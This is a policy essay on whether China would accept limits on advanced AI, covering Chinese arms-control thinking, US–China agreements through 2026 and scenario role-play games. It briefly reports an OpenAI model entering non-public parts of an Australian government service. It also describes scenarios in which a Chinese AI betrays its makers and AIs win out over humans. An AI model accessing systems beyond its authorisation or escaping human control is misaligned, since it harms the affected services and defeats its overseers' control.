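Chinese strategists were suspicious of arms control long before they began to discuss AI. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) cites the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative text from the army's Academy of Military Sciences, which describes arms control as a "struggle" between great powers. The paper finds that Chinese strategists generally see American calls for nuclear talks as a trap, meant to lock in American superiority and win the moral high ground. Even so, some of the same strategists thought agreements between Washington and Moscow could help China by reducing the risk of nuclear war.

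Luo Xi (2020), a military researcher at the Academy, leaves the question partly open. In *大国竞争驱动下的美俄核战略调整* ("Great-power competition and the adjustment of American and Russian nuclear strategy"), Luo blames the collapse of Cold War treaties on great-power rivalry and a revived belief that nuclear wars can be won. Luo recommends that China adjust its own nuclear posture in response and consider arms control diplomacy, among other things, when doing so.

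Guo Xiaobing, He Qisong and Zhang Jiadong take different positions in a January 2026 *Global Times* roundtable, *"军控时代"正在走向终结吗* ("Is the 'arms control era' coming to an end?"). He Qisong, of East China University of Political Science and Law, writes that Washington supports arms control to restrict others while developing its own forces. Zhang, of Fudan, wants red lines for AI in military decisions, because without them people might lose the ability to stop a war from escalating. Zhang would discuss nuclear weapons, space weapons, cyberattacks and AI together. Such talks would include fields where the United States is strong, so Beijing might find them fairer than a treaty that counted only warheads, but they would also take much longer.

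Guo, who directs the arms control centre at CICIR, is the most positive of the three. He credits arms control with helping to prevent nuclear war, slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and freeing money for economic development. But in his account, the main American and Soviet treaties came after the two sides had reached rough nuclear parity in the late 1960s. An adviser who applied this history to AI might tell Beijing to catch up with the United States before agreeing to limits.

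In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu Riqiang, a nuclear specialist at Renmin University, gives Chinese readers a more practical reason for caution. He recounts that, of four American options for the first strategic arms talks with Moscow, Henry Kissinger preferred a modest one but wanted to satisfy Americans who favoured disarmament. Kissinger advised President Nixon to propose stricter options first, and attached on-site inspections to them because he knew the Soviet Union would refuse. The two countries then settled on the modest option. A Chinese official who remembered this might wonder whether an American offer of an AI ceiling with foreign inspectors was sincere.

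McGuire is certain that Beijing would treat any agreement to limit AI capabilities as arms control, and so with suspicion. Some Chinese scholars doubt that limiting AI is so similar to arms control. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its nature and effects, and that thinking in terms of the United States and the Soviet Union leaves out everyone else. If officials agreed with them, bad memories of nuclear talks would matter less, but a deal designed by Washington and Beijing alone would also look less sensible.

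### Did arms control weaken the Soviet Union?

American writers report a more specific Chinese belief, that arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire says leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army hold it. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now runs the AI Policy Network, heard a similar view in Beijing shortly before the May 2026 summit. When he brought up American and Soviet nuclear coordination, he recalls in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

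This belief is hard to trace to a Chinese text. McGuire doesn't name one, and Beall doesn't name his counterpart. McGuire's remark about a "struggle" matches the 2013 book, but Hiim and Trøan don't mention Soviet decline in their account of a decade of Chinese writing.

Chinese scholars who have written about the period under their own names mostly draw other lessons:

- Wu lists what Mikhail Gorbachev gave up. He stopped insisting that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles count British and French ones, then agreed to destroy the whole class, and offered to halve strategic weapons. Wu says openly that one purpose of arms control is to limit an opponent and steer competition towards one's own strengths. Yet he also considers the American and Soviet agreements effective, and he thinks China should study them because it will probably have to join some form of arms control before long.
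- Guo (2019), in *美国退出《中导条约》的动因与影响浅析*, an article on the American withdrawal from the missile treaty of 1987, calls that treaty a milestone and a pillar of global stability. Wu Chunsi, in *Arms Control and World Order*, says it gave the two superpowers the basic trust they needed for further cuts. Both were writing about the treaty in which Gorbachev made some of his largest concessions.
- Zhao Xuegong (2021), a historian at Nankai University, describes in *核武器与冷战时期美国对苏联的政策* ("Nuclear weapons and American policy towards the Soviet Union during the Cold War") how Washington used nuclear weapons to press Moscow for political concessions. He adds that leaders on both sides came to see limits on the arms race as vital.
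- He Qisong thinks the United States tried to ruin the Soviet economy through its missile defence programme. On this view the danger came from racing, and a limit might have protected the weaker economy.

The Party's broader inquiry into the Soviet collapse focused mainly on issues other than arms control. According to a 2018 commentary in The Japan Times, Chinese government think tanks put much of the blame on Gorbachev for not being ruthless enough, and the leadership concluded that it needed strong economic growth to stay in power. Someone who despises Gorbachev could easily count his arms treaties among his weaknesses, which may be how the belief spreads in conversation without a well-known text behind it.

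Some Western scholarship supports the suspicion behind it. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Washington used the idea of strategic stability to tip the nuclear balance against Moscow in the talks that led to the START I treaty. But START I can't have caused the Soviet collapse, because the two sides signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, and it took effect only in 1994. The 1987 treaty came early enough to matter, and it required Moscow to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington, but its effect was still small compared with that of the Soviet economic crisis and the nationalist movements in the republics.

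Some military writers and advisers probably do hold this belief, but it is not the usual conclusion of the Chinese arms control specialists named here. Distrust of American motives is much more common. In *View From Beijing* (2020), Tong Zhao describes a long-standing Chinese suspicion that the strong impose arms control and the weak accept it. According to an earlier Carnegie Endowment commentary, many Chinese strategists consider arms control a game of power politics.

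These two readings of Soviet history imply opposite advice on AI. If concessions weakened Moscow, Beijing should refuse limits while it is behind. If the expense of the arms race weakened Moscow, Beijing should consider a fair limit before it spends too much on chips and data centres. Tong Zhao reports that Beijing was confident of outcompeting Washington in the long run, so its leaders may not have expected to share the Soviet Union's fate.

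### Who listens to these experts?

The experts could reach decision-makers in quite different ways. The last column below is inferred from their jobs, because Chinese leaders rarely reveal whose advice they take.

| Expert | Position | Likely route to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister, now at Tsinghua | Contacts in the foreign ministry |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua dean and head of a government expert committee on AI governance | Advice to the science ministry |
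| Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao | Tsinghua security scholars | Reports on unofficial talks with Americans |
| Zeng Yi | Scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Expert committees and UN bodies |
| Guo Xiaobing | Head of arms control research at CICIR | Reports to the security services |
| Luo Xi | Researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences | Research for the army's leadership |
| Wu Riqiang | Professor at Renmin University | Mainly published research |

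Chinese scholars can have considerable influence on domestic law. A contributor to ChinaFile describes how Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University led the drafting of a model privacy law in 2019, then took part in the whole legislative process. The law that China adopted in 2021 somewhat resembles his draft. Three groups of legal scholars have now written model AI laws. One would require companies to set up whistleblower systems, and would penalise companies that retaliated against employees for reporting safety concerns. Whistleblowers can also help check compliance with an international agreement, so a domestic law that protects them could help prepare for one.

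Arms control experts seem to have less influence. Tong Zhao describes them as scattered and without a strong voice, and says that talks need the top leadership's approval to gain momentum. Xiao sees a related problem in both countries, an "expertise-authority gap" in which people in companies and universities understand the newest AI best, but officials make policy and would manage a crisis. If Xi asked whether a ceiling should cover military data centres, an army officer who knows less about AI than Zeng could therefore have more influence on the answer.

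An institution's name can also make a text seem more important than it is. CISS published the report on soft rules by Zhu and Su, but Su was an undergraduate in a school of construction engineering. The report is reasonable evidence that the argument was familiar in 2023, but very weak evidence of anything the government had decided.

Censorship distorts published views in a fairly predictable way. Chinese scholars can safely accuse Washington of seeking dominance, but arguing that Beijing should give up a weapon or let in foreign inspectors is risky. Remarks that are slightly awkward for the government therefore deserve more weight. For example, Wu predicted, while Beijing was refusing trilateral talks, that China would probably have to join some form of arms control. Xiao also complained that Beijing has not published a clear agenda for the AI dialogue, which lets Washington shape much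 of it.

Some authors are more conciliatory when writing for foreigners than for Chinese readers, so it helps to compare versions. CISS published its June 2026 collection in English and Chinese, and both versions of Xiao's essay open with the same argument against treating AI only as a technological contest. The English version says that many people expect AI to feature prominently at the summit, while the Chinese version says only that some expect the leaders to mention it. That difference is small. Xiao's article on emergency contacts, written in English, contrasts more sharply with He Qisong's attack on American motives in a Chinese newspaper, but this may reflect the two writers' own opinions as much as their readers' tastes.

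Americans mostly meet a selected group of Chinese experts. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. These talks attract people who speak English, can travel and think cooperation is worth discussing. Suppose that 20 percent of China's security experts favoured serious limits on AI and were five times as likely as the others to attend. They would then make up about 56 percent of the Chinese participants (0.2 × 5 = 1, and 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.56), and an American could wrongly conclude that most Chinese experts wanted limits.

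Beall says that his Chinese counterparts raised their complaints in the same order, with export controls first, then rules on renting chips remotely, then blacklists. Perhaps they all cared about the same things, but they may also have been repeating an agreed message, in which case ten conversations would provide little more information than one.

Unofficial talks can change what experts believe and report to their governments, as American and Soviet scientists found in the Cold War. Xiao worries that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and that some fear that joining talks could make later travel harder. Sun recommends think-tank staff, scholars and retired officers for such talks. He does not include serving officers, whose views on limiting military AI are the hardest for foreigners to learn.

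## What has Beijing agreed to so far?

Chinese scholars can recommend limits that their government would never sign, so official agreements are better evidence of what Beijing will accept. Between 2023 and early December 2026, China joined declarations about the dangers of AI, promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and agreed with Washington on a dialogue and an incident channel, but none of these commitments limits Chinese AI development.

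### From Bletchley to Paris

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 at the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China. The United States, 26 other countries and the European Union also signed. The declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control. The signatories promised to cooperate and support research, but accepted no obligations that others could verify.

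At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, twenty-seven countries and the European Union went slightly further and agreed to work on shared thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. China sent a representative but didn't sign. The Chinese company Zhipu did sign a separate set of company pledges, including one not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep severe risks below thresholds of its own choosing. Nobody could enforce the pledge, but Zhipu had publicly promised more restraint than its government had.

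China signed the final statement of the February 2025 Paris AI summit, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. It was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, so it committed Beijing to no more than the Bletchley Declaration had.

### Why the Geneva talks stalled

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but never held a second round under Biden. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese one. Singer says the Americans expected to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese expected to discuss export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also blame the choice of delegates, and want each government to send both senior officials and technical experts.

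The failure shows that a technical exchange on safety was not a priority for Beijing in 2024, or at least not for the ministry in charge. Singer thinks such an exchange has better prospects now. Shanghai AI Lab has since built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has described its results as similar to his company's. Singer proposes that the two governments compare how they organise their testing, but not the techniques they use to extract sensitive information from a model.

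### Human control of weapons

In May 2024, an American official publicly urged China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had already done. Xi made that commitment with Biden in Lima that November, and both governments published it.

China agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, though it had shown no sign of wanting to automate that decision. The promise still has some value, because a country with a small arsenal that fears a surprise attack has a reason to automate its retaliation. But a foreign government would find it very hard to tell whether a person or a computer program would give the order.

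China has been less consistent at the international summits on military AI. In The Hague in February 2023, it joined the United States in endorsing a short call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

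None of these documents was binding, so the burden of complying is a poor explanation on its own for China's refusals. Xi made the nuclear promise only two months after the Seoul summit, which suggests that Beijing objected more to the forum or the details of the text than to the principle of human control. In A Coruña, it may also have been unwilling to accept rules that Washington had turned down.

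### Beijing, May 2026

AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but it is missing from both governments' main summaries of the results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang names eight fields for more exchanges, including public health and tourism but not AI.

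The agreement on AI became public on 19 May, when a foreign ministry spokesman answered a question at a daily briefing. He said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He didn't mention guardrails, so the May agreement committed the two governments only to talks.

The omission from the summaries may have more to do with the summit than with AI. Liu (2026) writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington promoted deals after the summit while Beijing promoted a doctrine, and that an agreement to talk about AI fitted neither very well. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang was more critical, calling the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

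### Washington, September 2026

The promised dialogue began in New York on 20 September, 28 months after Geneva, as one item in a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This time both governments sent the same kind of official, though neither man was an AI specialist.

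Four days later, Xi told Trump that their countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI, but not restricting its development.

Both governments then published the agreement. The two versions, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes, differ in small ways:

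| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

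The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government continued to call it AI. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to check American announcements of Chinese agreement against what Beijing publishes.

Bessent had focused on the incident channel in the talks before the summit, so this part of the agreement looks like an American request that Beijing granted. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

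Neither government has explained when it would use the AI channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that they hadn't announced who would staff it, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. It is unclear from the published terms, for example, whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about an incident like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

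### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent set out his aims for the next stage, in which he expected the two governments to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not include these aims.

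On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence.

Beijing protested but did not cancel the meeting. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Xi even greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. China had other reasons to keep relations calm, since it was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and its trade truce with Washington was due to expire in January. Xi's restraint is therefore weak evidence that pressure over chips makes Beijing more cooperative on AI, especially as he made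 no visible new concession.

The public accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI differ a good deal:

- Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they hadn't discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously.
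- In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The account contains no guardrails and no military pledge.

The military pledge is therefore less secure than the nuclear one of 2024, which both governments put in writing. Its meaning is also uncertain, because in the same interview Bessent described it both as requiring humans to take part in every military decision and as covering only major operations. The broader version would require both countries to change weapons they already use, since their navies have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The narrower version would change very little and repeats what China had already written in its 2025 white paper. Udinmwen (2026), in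 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

The same day, Xi, Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI but promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three set no date for the dialogue and made no arms control commitments. But China had suspended its nuclear talks with Washington in 2024, so agreeing to this dialogue was arguably a bigger change of position than anything it accepted on AI in Shenzhen.

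### Did the November dialogue take place?

There is no public sign that a session took place. The two governments had announced no date by 17 November, and as of early December neither appears to have published an account of one. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen doesn't mention a session either.

Officials may have discussed AI privately in Shenzhen and counted that as the exchange. Bessent had expected the summit to advance the dialogue, and the American wording, "by November", would let his government count an earlier conversation. The Chinese wording is harder to satisfy, because Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a "next round" in November, which suggests a meeting like the one in New York.

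If the session was delayed, the reason isn't public. Beijing might have been angry about the chip rules, or the two sides might not have been ready. The dialogue has produced no published result on testing, where Bessent had hoped for progress. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Who proposes and who refuses?

In most scenarios, including Plan A, Washington proposes limits and Beijing decides whether to accept them. Some real agreements followed this pattern. The United States asked for the nuclear promise and pushed for the incident channel, and China agreed to both.

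Beijing has asked for broader rules on AI, but Washington has refused. At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on its dangers, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump conceded that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) had similarly described Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs at the White House talks in September. Trump had also dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, at about the time Beijing was calling a proposed slowdown an American trick.

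Xi's calls for coordination and human control of AI look a little like the Chinese position in *AI 2027*, but the Chinese leaders in that scenario offer "unprecedented concessions" for a pause. Xi has offered no restraint on Chinese models in exchange for what he asks. He can also expect Trump to reject global rules, so he can look responsible without having to negotiate the details.

Plan A's central prediction about Beijing remains untested because no American president has offered China a verified ceiling on AI. China's failure to accept such a deal so far is therefore not evidence against the prediction.

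### What the agreements cost China

Limits on AI range from a hotline to a moratorium. China's commitments are at or near the weakest end of that range, except for two promises about military uses, which don't include inspections.

| Date | What China accepted | Place on the ladder | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Below a hotline | None |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Below a hotline | A day of officials' time |
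| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Ban on one use | An option it had shown no sign of wanting |
| May 2026 | A future dialogue on AI | Below a hotline | None |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Hotline | Staff, and embarrassment if it reports an accident |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, in Bessent's account | Ban on some uses | Very little on the narrower reading |
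| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", in Trump's account | Unclear | None until someone defines them |

An exchange of testing methods would come next after the hotline. Bessent has proposed one, and China hasn't publicly agreed.

Signing an agreement that requires little sacrifice reveals little about Beijing's willingness to accept limits on AI, because reluctant and willing governments would both sign it. Suppose that Beijing would have to give up 1 unit of economic and military advantage for a hotline and 50 for a ceiling. If it were willing to give up 20 units to make AI safer, it would sign only the hotline agreement, and if it were willing to give up 80, it would sign both. An observer who has seen only the hotline agreement can't tell which is true, and six more agreements requiring the same small sacrifice wouldn't help.

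Refusing an undemanding agreement can reveal more than signing one. A government that won't make a small concession is unlikely to make a much larger one, unless it objects to something other than the size of the concession. China's refusal to sign the Seoul statement on risk thresholds is the most worrying example, because a ceiling would need thresholds too. But Britain and South Korea organised that summit, and Beijing may have wanted to settle such questions in a forum where it had more influence. China has turned down American requests in the past and then accepted similar terms in another setting, so the refusal isn't conclusive.

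The incident channel could still produce better evidence of Beijing's willingness to accept limits, because using it would be harder than agreeing to it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, although a direct telephone link had connected the two ministries since 2008. If a Chinese company's model broke into a foreign network, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to tell Washington before it found out. A prompt warning would expose a leading company to blame and possibly to American sanctions. If Beijing gave one anyway, it would show that it was willing to accept some harm to its own interests for the sake of safety.

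## Do the scenarios give Chinese leaders American reasoning?

China has given up so little in its agreements on AI that outsiders can learn almost nothing from them about how its leaders reason. Scenario writers have to rely on their own idea of what Chinese leaders would think. They risk mirror-imaging, which means portraying those leaders as seeing the world the way people in Washington or San Francisco do.

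Richards Heuer warned American intelligence analysts about this mistake in articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer 1999) gives an example from 1977, when American agencies found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa, which later built six nuclear bombs. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy on whom it could usefully drop one.

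Heuer accepts that an analyst who knows nothing about the other side's thinking may have to ask what Americans would do in its place, but advises against putting much confidence in the answer. In the book's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, he warns that Americans often misjudge both what another country wants and how it makes decisions. Scenario authors can make either mistake about China.

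### The estimate of September 1962

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet military build-up in Cuba was meant to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to install nuclear missiles there, because doing so would depart from its usual practice and might provoke an invasion. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

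Sherman Kent ran the CIA board that drafted the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) explains that his analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they looked at how carefully Moscow had behaved in earlier crises. They also assumed that Soviet leaders knew how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba, and reasoned that a cautious government that knew this would not risk putting missiles there.

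Kent was aware of mirror-imaging, and he calls seeing the world through the other man's eyes the first rule of estimating. But Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, finds that Kent's colleagues had in effect imagined "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. They apparently never checked whether Soviet leaders understood it that well. Nikita Khrushchev expected that the Americans would not dare to act once the missiles were ready to fire.

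The estimate was therefore right about Moscow's goals but wrong about its beliefs. A scenario can fail in the same way. China's leaders surely want to stay in power and avoid American domination, as *AI 2027* assumes, but they will pursue those goals as the scenario describes only if they also believe that superintelligence is close and will be decisive.

### Treating a rival as alien

Kent also describes the opposite error. One intelligence service set up a team to imitate the Kremlin and hired former Communists for it. The team soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" to Soviet problems, which Kent thought Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored.

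Kent came close to this error. He found the decision to send missiles so incredible that he looked for its cause in peculiarities of the Soviet system, such as a conspiratorial preference for stolen documents over an ambassador's reports. These may have played a part, but Smith points to a simpler motive. Khrushchev feared losing Cuba to an American invasion, and many governments would take risks to protect an ally.

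Writers on China make the same mistake if they jump to ideology or deceit to explain a decision that has an ordinary reason. Beijing's refusal of most of Nvidia's H200 chips makes sense for a government that doesn't want to depend on a rival's factories. The United States has committed tens of billions of dollars to chip factories at home for a similar reason. The refusal looks strange to someone who thinks every government wants the best AI as soon as possible.

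### A fair test

Similarities between Chinese leaders' reasoning in a scenario and American reasoning don't prove projection, because two governments in the same position may reach the same conclusion independently. In 1986, China's weapons designers urged their leaders to test faster before the superpowers could freeze the competition. American designers in their place might have given the same advice. *AI 2027* portrays Beijing as fearing a widening American lead, and Xi's remarks to the Politburo about China's technological gaps suggest that this fear is real, whatever the portrayal was based on.

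To show that a scenario projects American reasoning onto Chinese leaders, a critic needs evidence that the portrayal follows from beliefs common among Americans, and evidence from China that contradicts it. If the evidence from China supports the portrayal, the portrayal is right. If there is no evidence from China, the critic can say only that the portrayal is an untested assumption, which is a weaker criticism.

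Americans also differ in what they believe about AI. President Trump has dismissed fears of extinction from AI, though Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that whoever wins AI wins. The belief that superintelligence is a few years away is most common in AI companies and among the researchers around them. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since become much earlier, but a Chinese leader who still expected superintelligence in the 2040s would agree with many AI researchers of three years ago. Some scenario authors may be attributing their own colleagues' outlook to both governments.

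| Assumption | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China runs a national project | The leading AI companies still compete, and no such project is publicly visible | Contradicted so far |
| A single leader decides | Xi can settle a question that reaches him, but ministries write the rules and can delay them | Supported for a crisis, contradicted for carrying out a long agreement |
| Leaders believe superintelligence is imminent | Official plans and chip purchases put industry first, though a Party journal has discussed an "intelligence explosion" | Contradicted so far |
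| Weakness leads to consent | Trailing states have both refused and accepted limits, and nobody has offered Beijing a ceiling | Unknown |
| Technology creates trust | Chinese regulators suspected American chips of hidden controls, while China accepts human inspectors in its chemical plants | Contradicted for American devices, unknown for jointly built ones |

Of the views attributed to Chinese leaders, the belief that superintelligence is imminent is the most likely to be a projection of American reasoning, at least in *AI 2027*, which required Beijing to adopt something like that belief by mid-2026. This judgment is based on the leaders' behaviour, since nobody outside the leadership knows what the Politburo believes in private. Plan A is less open to this criticism, because Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese leaders are very worried about AI now and the plan predicts that they will change their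 minds.

The national project partly fits the test. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people. *AI 2027* gives China a similar project, though Chinese companies have not acted as the scenario describes. But the project also makes sense for any country in China's position, because a country with few chips can gain by pooling them. *AI 2027* also keeps the American companies separate in 2026, so its Chinese project is not simply a copy of an American plan.

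Portraying China as having a single decision-maker is closer to the opposite error, which is making Chinese politics too unlike American politics. *AI 2027* gives Washington many competing voices, but Beijing only a General Secretary and two factions. If it had modelled Chinese politics on American politics, it would have included rival agencies and corporate lobbying, and its Beijing would have been more realistic.

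American writers from Aschenbrenner to McGuire believe that a weaker China will be more cooperative. They may be attributing American reasoning to Chinese leaders, but evidence from China can't show this unless Beijing receives a serious offer. The hope that technology can create trust is more typical of engineers than of Americans in general, and the two governments in *AI 2027* don't share it at first.

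### Westerners in the role of China

Heuer recommends role-playing to break fixed habits of thought. He argues that people have to act the part of a foreign leader, with others playing against them, and not just imagine how the leader would react. He adds that such games usually make players see some things differently, though they don't give a "right" answer.

How well role play represents China depends on what the players know about their parts. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of Intelligence Rising, a game about competition between governments and AI companies. Its designers gave players information sheets on their organisations and characters. Tencent and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. Unless the sheets explained how Chinese companies deal differently with their government, a player could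 easily run Tencent as if it were Alphabet.

In one later game, the participant who played China began making secret moves with large amounts of resources. This participant had played before and knew how to use the rules, so the moves are weak evidence about Beijing.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler describes playing a game based on *AI 2027*. About a dozen people took part with a facilitator from the scenario's team, drawing on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and AI improved at the speed *AI 2027* forecasts, whatever the players did. In a game like this, a Chinese leader who doubts that superintelligence is near is soon proved wrong. Real leaders might hold that view for years, and might be right, so the game can't show whether they will abandon it.

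The AI Futures Project has also run a game called "Optimal China", in which China was highly competent, very worried about AI, and unwilling to accept either human extinction or American dominance. The other players acted as they expected real companies and governments to act. China wanted a pause but had little to offer a United States that was ahead and unwilling to stop, and the AIs won easily. In an earlier game, which resembled Plan A and had a worried and competent American president, the two countries managed to pause, and humans stayed in control. China was in a weak position there too, and couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

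"Optimal China" is useful evidence about bargaining power, because it suggests that a willing China might fail to get an unwilling United States to agree to limits on AI. However, the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more boldly. The game is not evidence about whether China would be willing, because the organisers decided in advance that it would be.

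*Human vs. Machine* (2024) avoids having Westerners guess what Beijing would do. People play only the American side in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, after a new AI-enabled weapon has failed to perform as intended. The researchers randomly assign them a China that wants to escalate or one that wants to keep the status quo. The game can show whether the Americans' choices depend on which China they face, though not which is more realistic.

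Games about AI agreements could use the same method to test Chinese consent. Suppose organisers run 20 games with the same offer from Washington. In ten, they tell the people playing China that superintelligence is three years away. In the other ten, they tell the players that AI is one industrial technology among several and that time favours China. If the players sign in eight of the first ten games but only two of the second ten, consent depends mostly on the briefing, and researchers would need to find out which briefing is closer to what the Politburo hears.

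### What Chinese readers saw of *AI 2027*

Chinese readers could in principle point out errors in how the scenarios portray Beijing, but much of the early Chinese coverage of AI 2027 left that portrayal out. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine items that appeared between 4 and 7 April 2025, just after the scenario's release. The most prominent article ran on the financial site Sina Finance and the news site The Paper. Its timeline skips from early to late 2026 and then to March 2027, omitting the Chinese leadership's change of heart in mid-2026 and the theft of an American model in February 2027.

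Other items had similar gaps. A video with Chinese subtitles showed 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander and stopped before they discussed the race with China. Another video covered most of the Chinese plot but skipped the protests against the Party. A writer on Tencent News cut the geopolitics but kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, and joked that it had surely woken up already.

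The fullest accounts appeared in obscure places. One blogger, who may not live in China, included the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers, but thinly disguised China as "East Big". Another writer presented the scenario as science fiction, which made it easier to mention Taiwan. That account had 24 views two weeks later.

Readers on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, were much more outspoken in a thread that had more than 155,000 views. Many commenters objected to China's role as the antagonist, and some suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy. One took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well. The complaints the study reports are about hostility to China, which is different from mirror-imaging because a hostile scenario can still describe Chinese leaders' reasoning accurately.

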